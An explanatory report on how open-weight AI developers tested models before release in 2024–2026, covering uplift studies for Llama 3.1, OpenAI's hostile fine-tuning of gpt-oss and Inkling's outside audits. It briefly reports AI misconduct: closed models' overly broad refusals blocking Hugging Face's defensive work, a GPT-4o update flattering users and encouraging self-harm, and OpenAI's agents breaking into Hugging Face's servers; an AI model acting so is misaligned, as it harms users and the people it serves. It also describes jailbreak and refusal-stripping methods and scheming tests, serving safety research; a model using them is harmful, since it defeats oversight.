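# Voluntary pre-release testing and delays by developers of open-weight AI models, 2024–2026

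## Open weights and what can be checked before release

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer cannot take a model back once its weights are published, so any safety check that could change the decision to publish has to happen beforehand. From 2024 to 2026, few laws specified what developers had to check. Some developers still tested their models for dangerous abilities, invited outsiders to do the same, postponed releases or wrote rules for themselves, while others did much less. These checks became more important over the same period because open models were catching up with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimated that the best open models were less than a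 year behind the best closed ones.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. People often call models with public weights "open source". This is usually wrong, because most come without the training data or training code. Meta's Llama models, for example, carry a restrictive licence and include only the code needed to run them.

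A company can keep a model to itself, offer hosted access, let customers fine-tune the hosted model, or put the weights online, with each step giving outsiders more access. With hosted access, people use the model through an app or a programming interface (an API) while the model stays on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the customer's own examples. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats putting the weights online as the important boundary, because the developer can then no longer update filters, watch for abuse, close accounts or switch the system off.

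Filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, are the easiest safeguard to lose. A developer can ship them with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave them out, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use, because the copy runs on the user's own hardware or on a rented cloud machine. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies that specialise in hosting open models know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

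Refusals are different because the developer trains them into the weights, so they remain in downloaded copies. But a user can remove them by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that even leading safety-training methods have consistently failed within dozens of training steps. The best defences that second parties have attacked lasted several hundred steps, but several thousand may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Another technique, "abliteration", removes refusals by altering the model directly. A search for "abliterated" on the hosting site Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

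Running and retraining the largest models still takes serious computing power and skill. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the danger may not be confined to well-funded groups, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Users also trick hosted models into giving forbidden answers, and customers have overridden their safeguards through fine-tuning services, but the company can close the account or withdraw the service when it finds out.

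In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025 and had no way to recall. When they wrote, users were downloading it from Hugging Face over three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep and share their copies. They get a repaired version only if they choose to install it.

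Waiting keeps a developer's options open, because model weights can be released at any time but can't be withdrawn afterward. Tse and colleagues also conclude that the danger threshold should be lower for an open-weight release than for a hosted one. An ability that is tolerable in a monitored service may be unacceptable in a model that anyone can alter.

### Why publish weights at all

The first argument for openness is that it helps research. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal computations, and they need a model that its developer will not retire if they want to repeat an experiment. DeepSeek's R1 gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier model to study. But Kapoor and colleagues observe that tracing a bias to its source also requires the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release.

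Privacy is the most straightforward benefit. A hospital or a bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside company. Groups with little money can also adapt a finished model to a minority language or a specialised task that a large developer would ignore.

One argument for open weights is that they increase competition, because any firm with servers can sell access to the model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, argues that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the effect reaches the markets for chips and computing power, which a few companies dominate.

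The most disputed claim is that open weights help defenders against attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work as if it were an attack. It used open-weight models instead. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that the opposite effect on safeguards seemed to him "at least as likely". The Hugging Face case shows that overly broad refusals can hamper a defender. It is weaker evidence that defenders need public weights, since a developer could give vetted security teams a hosted model with fewer restrictions.

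### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A dangerous model can therefore have low marginal risk. For example, reciting facts about a pathogen that are also on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the answer looks alarming in a test.

Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst first identifies the attacker and the method of attack, then establishes how much of that harm already occurs without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make the harm worse, estimates how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. Those six studies, taken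 alone, had not shown that open models increase risk, though this did not prove the models safe.

Marginal risk can differ sharply between kinds of misuse. In early 2024 the same team judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers and defenders had long had comparable tools, and considerable for faked sexual images of real people, which open image models had made easy for non-experts to produce. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. A developer may compare its model with a web search, the best closed system or last month's open release, and small increases in risk over many releases can add up to a large one. The assessment does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model.

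### The US starting point: monitor, do not restrict

US policy adopted marginal risk as its test almost at once. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the task and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published on 30 July, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

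NTIA's *Recommendations* instead advised the government to monitor open models. The government would collect evidence on what they can do, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Action could go as far as licensing models before release or allowing only hosted access. NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and in an open one, because a restriction works best before the weights are out. It also asked the government to define which models should be tested before release, with the results made public as far as possible.

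The choice therefore stayed with developers for the time being. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks, and that proof that a restriction was necessary might arrive only after someone had built or released the model.

### What a developer can do before release

There is no common standard for what a developer should do with that freedom. The measures researchers propose fall into a rough order, but developers have to make some decisions, especially those about training data, much earlier than that order suggests.

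1. Test the model as it stands. Developers use automated question sets, attacks by hired experts and uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model and without it. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks are the usual subjects. A bad result is informative, a good one less so: David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that such tests "cannot show that it is safe".

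2. Test the model as an attacker might alter it. In worst-case fine-tuning the developer trains its own model for harm, to estimate the most damage its release could enable. Testing only the unaltered model sets a floor under that estimate and can miss the worst case by a wide margin. Fine-tuning is also just one form of tampering. Attackers can merge models or cut parts out of them, and no standard procedure covers the whole range.

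3. Let outsiders test it. Auditors who can only send prompts cannot try these alterations, so Tse and colleagues call for full access to the weights and internal states. The testers may be private firms, academics or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

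4. Reduce what the model can do. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data or try to make the finished model "unlearn" it. The evidence so far favours filtering, since a user cannot easily reawaken knowledge the model never had. The user can still hand the model a textbook.

5. Decide by a written rule. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Many companies adopted one after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the advisory group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or gradual release and a red zone in which release stops.

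6. Wait, or open access in stages. Under a staged release the developer might offer hosted access first and the weights later. It then sees how people use and misuse the model while it can still change its plans.

7. Publish the results. The usual place is the model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its abilities, tests and limits. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to state there or elsewhere which safety tasks they have done themselves and which they leave to the companies that build on the model.

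Not every model needs all seven. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that surpass the best closed models, and use lighter measures for those far behind. A missing test is therefore a more serious omission for a leading system than for a small one. Pre-release testing means safety evaluation completed before the weights are public. A study that appears a month later cannot stop the release, even if it is excellent science.

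### What "voluntary" means

A measure is voluntary if no law in force required it for that release. Whether a measure qualifies depends on when and where the model was released, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have introduced documentation and disclosure duties since 2025. Motive does not affect the classification, so testing a model to reassure customers or head off regulation still counts as voluntary.

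Events in Washington in August 2026 show that testing described as voluntary can still be hard to refuse. In June, President Trump had signed an order that allowed the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House presented companies with a framework for the tests. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, described a voluntary review that excluded open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drew on unnamed sources in the US press. In its wording, developers of the most capable closed models must voluntarily submit them, and some in the industry thought it risky to bypass the review. Nine days after the framework was presented, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed reports that the White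 House was preparing to include powerful open models, which made their exemption look fragile.

A developer that voluntarily tested one model has no legal duty to test the next unless a new law requires it, and it may be able to rewrite any published promise to keep testing.

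## Testing whether a model helps attackers: Meta and Llama 3.1 405B

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. Before the release, Meta voluntarily ran two experiments to test whether the model made people better at hacking or at planning a chemical or biological attack, and it reported no significant effect in either case. In Meta's own comparisons the model was roughly level with an early-2024 version of GPT-4, so the results are not evidence about the much stronger open models of 2026. The method is still useful, and so is the dispute about whether Meta tested the right version of its model.

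### How an uplift study works

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines uplift as the additional risk from a new technology compared with existing ones, such as web search. An uplift study therefore measures marginal risk by experiment.

Researchers first decide which kind of attacker they are concerned about and choose a safe substitute for the attack, such as a written plan, a harmless laboratory procedure or a practice computer network. They then recruit people with skills similar to that attacker's, because a model that helps a beginner may only slow an expert down.

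They also need a comparison. They can divide the participants, ideally at random, into a control group with ordinary tools such as internet access and another group with the same tools plus the model. Alternatively, everyone can attempt one task without the model and a similar task with it, which takes fewer people because each person's talent affects both attempts. But people learn from their first attempt, so in a careful study, half of them start with the model.

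When time runs out, researchers count the steps each participant completed, or experts grade the work, preferably without knowing who had access to the model. Researchers then use a statistical test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one they found. If the result is more than 5%, they conventionally call the difference "not significant".

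A small study can miss a real effect, so a result that is "not significant" does not show that the model gave no help. Suppose a study compares ten teams that have the model with ten that do not. By the standard formula, it has an 80% chance of detecting the model's help only if that help is worth about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above 90% of the control teams. With a hundred teams on each side, the study has the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Halving the smallest effect a study can reliably detect takes roughly four times as many participants. A null result from a small study is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

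An average can also understate catastrophic risk. If the model makes no difference to most teams but turns one in fifty into a serious threat, the average will barely change.

### The hacking experiment

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), a security paper that Meta published alongside the model, describes the cyber study in the most detail. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. In the first one-hour session, they tried to break into a practice system on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, using the internet but no language model. In the second, they attacked a different system of similar difficulty and could use Llama 3.1 405B as well as the internet.

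The researchers divided each attack into phases: scanning the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges. They recorded how many phases each person completed and how long each phase took. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase in either session.

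The novices' result is too uncertain to be reassuring. Nine minutes is a large saving in a one-hour exercise, but individual results varied so much that chance could explain it. With 31 people each compared with themselves, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average improvement was at least about half the standard deviation of the individual improvements. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects.

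The result is even harder to interpret because everyone worked without the model first, so practice may account for some of the novices' improvement. The model could also have helped more than the results show, because some second sessions overlapped with scheduled meetings and some volunteers hesitated to interrupt its long answers, wanting to give the observers complete output. Experts' opinions of the model were mixed. One found it good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying a specific exploit to try.

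Meta also tested the model without human attackers. In 250 simulated phishing conversations, it tried to persuade another language model, playing the victim, to do something unsafe such as installing malware. Four people graded a small sample without knowing which model produced which conversation. They gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 on a five-point scale of persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

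In a simulated ransomware attack, the model could find open ports and services but never got an exploit to work. Wan and colleagues had not tried elaborate prompting or fine-tuning, and they warned that an attacker who did might have more success. The model did best on small, artificial programs with planted flaws, where it beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth. Meta judged the overall cyber risk comparable to that of other leading models, open and closed.

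### Planning a chemical or biological attack

Meta used separate groups for the weapons study. Teams of two had six hours to write an operational plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The scenarios covered obtaining, producing, weaponizing and delivering the agent. Teams had to address practical problems such as buying restricted materials and avoiding detection.

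Control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had a Llama 3 model, either the 405B or the smaller 70B. Meta had connected the models to web search, programming tools and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This made the test more realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can connect it to similar tools.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded every stage of each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. To reduce individual bias, they followed a Delphi process, a structured method for bringing expert judgments closer together, and Meta then pooled the scores. It found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed the two models separately or split the chemical scenarios from the biological ones. Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks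 more likely or more dangerous.

Outsiders can't tell whether this null result makes only dramatic help from the model unlikely, or moderate help as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions a preliminary study and a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs), which indicated that the sample was large enough. But Meta did not publish the number of teams, the smallest effect the study was meant to detect, the scores or their margins of error. The separate analyses are weaker still because each used fewer teams.

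Meta also did not state whether it assigned teams at random or whether the graders knew which teams had used the model. The exercise ended with a written plan, so it did not test whether the model could help someone carry out the laboratory work, which may take months and fail for reasons the plan did not anticipate.

### Red teaming and removable filters

Alongside the experiments, a red team of cybersecurity, machine-learning and language specialists tried to provoke harmful answers. They presented forbidden requests as fiction, asked the model to play a villain, mixed languages, and started with innocent questions before gradually escalating. Long conversations generally produced more harmful answers than single questions. Several attacks kept working on successive versions of the model, especially when combined. Meta used the findings to improve its safety training.

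The team focused on prompt-based attacks because it considered them more realistic. That priority suits a hosted chatbot better than a model that users can retrain.

Meta released three filters with the model. Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, checks requests and answers for 13 categories of hazard and for abuse of programming tools. In Meta's tests, it reduced rule-breaking answers by 65% on average. When it checked both requests and answers in English, it reduced them by 86% but also roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override the model's instructions, and Code Shield looks for insecure code in the model's output.

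The three tools are separate from the 405B weights. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta described them as tools that developers could customise, and said it was working with partners such as Amazon's cloud business to distribute Llama with safety tools. Someone running a private copy can leave out all three, and can fine-tune away the refusals that Meta trained into the model. The only safeguards they cannot change are Meta's choices about the original training data. Meta gave the example of filtering out websites likely to contain personal information.

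### The Center for AI Policy's objection

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that wanted Congress to regulate advanced AI, argued that Meta had in effect run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". The group's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) gave Meta credit for voluntarily looking at catastrophic risks. But as far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version trained to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers had already stripped the safeguards from the earlier Llama 2 for $200, and the group saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons with its safeguards removed.

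Meta ran at least one test on a version of the model without the safety training. Wan and colleagues used this "helpful-only" model for the phishing simulation so that refusals would not hide its abilities.

Meta did not specify whether the model used in the two experiments with people had its safety training. The cyber results appear under a heading about risk "without guardrail mitigations", but Meta uses "guardrails" for separate filters such as Llama Guard, so the heading does not show that anyone had removed the trained refusals. If the weapons teams used the ordinary model, the null result could mean either that the model had little useful information or that it had some and refused to provide it. Only the first explanation would still be reassuring after the weights were public. Meta could have helped readers judge between them by publishing how often the model refused the teams' requests.

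The group's central criticism is consistent with Meta's papers, which contain no test of the model after hostile fine-tuning, for biology or anything else. Testing a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse requests, would not fully fill that gap, because an attacker can also train a model on specialised material to make it more capable in a dangerous field. However, "closed-source safety test" is a little unfair to a study that gave participants a searchable library and programming tools. Meta tried to strengthen the model with tools but did not report trying to do so by changing the weights.

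The group urged Congress to set minimum standards like those in its model legislation. That proposal would have required registration and "basic benchmark testing" for a model trained with as much computing power as Llama 3.1 405B, and full licensing at about two and a half times that amount. Meta had already gone beyond basic benchmarks, so a legal minimum would have addressed the gap the group identified only if it had specifically required tests on altered weights.

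### Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer

Meta published its release rules, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. Two months later it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. In the announcement, as relayed in PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, Meta promoted the models' ability to handle media other than text. The announcement does not show whether Meta repeated the human experiments, so the launch is not evidence that Meta kept or dropped the 2024 standard.

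Meta released its next open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a well-equipped personal computer. Meta trained it partly by distillation, using outputs from its larger hosted model, Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave it 35 points on a general capability index, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the hosted Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had given the benchmarking firm access before release to measure the model's performance rather than its danger.

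According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta did not consider Glimmer powerful enough to fall under its current safety framework but assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". It rated the risk "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning a system acting outside human control. Meta directly tested only the chemical and biological risk. It inferred the other two ratings because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings.

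For the chemical and biological assessment, Meta compared Glimmer's scores with those of three other open-weight models. Two are close to Glimmer in size, and the third, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is much larger.

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
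| Hazard-related biology (WMDP Bio) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazard-related chemistry (WMDP Chem) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Kimi K3 scored highest on all of these and on two further tests. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. It also tested the obstacles that usually stop real attackers and reached the same rating. For the method, it refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*.

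Meta improved on its 2024 reporting in one respect by publishing chemical and biological scores alongside those of named competitors, where the Llama 3 paper had given only a conclusion. But the card includes no experiment with people and no test after hostile fine-tuning, although it links to a separate report with more detail on the evaluations. Lighter testing is defensible for a small model that is less capable than others already available for download. Inferring the cyber rating is less satisfactory, because a generally weaker model can still improve sharply at one task when someone trains it for that task.

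Meta also changed its baseline. In 2024 it asked whether its model helped people more than the internet did, but for Glimmer it relied heavily on comparisons with other open-weight models. That baseline rises as those models improve.

The arguments for light testing do not hold for Muse Spark Open, a much larger open-weight model that Meta released on 15 October 2026. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model from a US company. According to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which relayed a report by the technology site SiliconANGLE, Meta built it on Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training for use outside its own services. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the model passed release criteria derived from the company's safety framework.

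An earlier hosted version, Muse Spark 1.1, came closer to Meta's danger threshold than Glimmer did. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* states that without safeguards, the company could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in either chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. Meta's framework defines these as abilities that could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta added several layers of safeguards to the hosted model, some of which cannot protect a downloaded copy. The two press accounts of the Muse Spark Open launch give no results from tests on a deliberately altered version.

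## Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning: gpt-oss and Inkling

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before publishing the weights, it trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then measured the result. Meta's Llama 3 papers include no such test. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, ran a fine-tuning study on its Inkling models in July 2026. Both companies concluded that their models added little to the danger from open models that people could already download. Those conclusions depend on how hard each company tried to make its model dangerous and which models it chose for comparison.

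### What a test of the released version misses

Trained refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the gpt-oss tests, gives an example from a test made up of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but after OpenAI's extra training it scored higher than the experts.

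Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), of the research group FAR.AI, use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They published a toolkit for measuring this gap and tried it on Llama 3 and Qwen models.

A worst-case test also has to include training that makes the model better at the dangerous task. This could even happen by accident, because training a model for ordinary biology or security work may improve skills that are also useful in an attack.

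In biology, most of OpenAI's improvement came from ending refusals and giving the model a web browser. In cybersecurity, the ordinary model had never refused the test questions, so ending refusals revealed nothing new.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its most effective training methods, which few real attackers could match.

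OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version further on biology, with web access, and another on "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. It kept the altered models private and published only a general description of the training.

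OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) poses two questions about the release:

- Could an attacker raise the model to "High" capability in biological and chemical weapons or in cybersecurity? OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines these levels. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.
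- Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology?

The first question is about the absolute level of danger, and the second is about marginal risk. OpenAI asked the second question only about biology. It excluded AI self-improvement, the framework's third category, from the hostile fine-tuning because it considered the model far from the High threshold and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

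In biology, the altered model did well on written questions and poorly at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | above the first, below the second |
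| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median); 54% (higher expert mark) | below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

OpenAI stressed the weakness in debugging procedures when it summarised these results, along with the model's inability to process images.

OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and trailed it on the other internal biology tests in the research paper. On four more question sets from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was on average about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access. Being level with o3 did not leave a large margin below High. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had published its safety document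 for ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product it treated as High in biology.

For the second question, OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but usually by a small margin. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where even the unaltered gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other developers' models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do.

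OpenAI did not fine-tune the other three models, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the small difference more reassuring.

In cybersecurity, extra training hardly helped. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. So many attempts might expose an intruder on a live system, but someone searching public code for flaws in private could make them without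 that risk.

OpenAI compared the hacking version only with o3, so the study indicates that gpt-oss was worse at hacking than OpenAI's best models, but not whether it was better than other open models.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues describe the risk judgment behind the release decision as a holistic process that considers likely attackers and available safeguards as well as test scores.

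### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. They received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and earlier results from a hosted model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to ask OpenAI's researchers questions. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent.

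Without outside review, the release would have looked slightly safer. OpenAI added training on laboratory errors, updated an old virology test and reported refusals separately from real failures. It also introduced TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviewers, and gpt-oss stood out most from other open models on this test.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and count the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. Another was to compare how refusals affected open and closed models. OpenAI thought this would be uninformative because closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless stand-in questions.

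The third was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap. METR (2025) noted that o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's rating could therefore depend on that benchmark alone. METR had also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, corrected it and reran every model.

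METR published its own account in October 2025. It had made 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six and partly addressed the last, a request for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the numbers, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Readers can therefore compare the scores with those of human experts, but not with OpenAI's thresholds.

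CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, criticized developers for measuring safety privately against standards they set themselves. That criticism applies to OpenAI's unpublished threshold, although OpenAI disclosed much more about the test than any law required.

METR reviewed the method but did not independently test the model or assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, though it states that its conclusions did not change. SecureBio did test the altered model, but it used R1-0528 as the open baseline, so OpenAI made the later comparisons with Kimi K2 and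 Qwen 3 itself.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and handles text, images and audio. On the same day the company previewed a smaller version, Inkling-Small, but held back its weights until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company published those weights on 30 July.

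Thinking Machines' launch post, *Inkling* (2026), acknowledges that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. The company therefore focused its release decision on whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Its report *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on 31 July, describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities.

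The internal tests covered dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, and the model's ability to use it. They also covered general misuse, including when the model operates tools, and harmful requests mixed with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Thinking Machines found both models in line with other open-weight models on all of these tests.

Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before release:

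- Scale AI looked for answers that broke the company's own rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, in conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

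That outside testing was broader than what OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, though only FAR.AI's work concerned the two domains in which OpenAI did its hostile fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate the model's abilities without safeguards, and concludes that Inkling gave no material uplift beyond existing open models. The card does not include the variants' scores in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and its safety figures are for the ordinary version. FORTRESS measures how a model handles adversarial prompts about serious threats and whether it still answers similar harmless ones. StrongREJECT uses known tricks for getting past refusals. Higher scores are better. The figures for the smaller model come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

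| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.AI) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

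Inkling resisted adversarial prompts far better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 42 points, and still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. Claude Fable 5 resisted more attacks than Inkling but failed on almost half of the harmless prompts. The models' StrongREJECT scores hardly differ. But if an attacker strips the refusals from both Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Inkling's lead becomes irrelevant, and the models' knowledge and capabilities matter instead.

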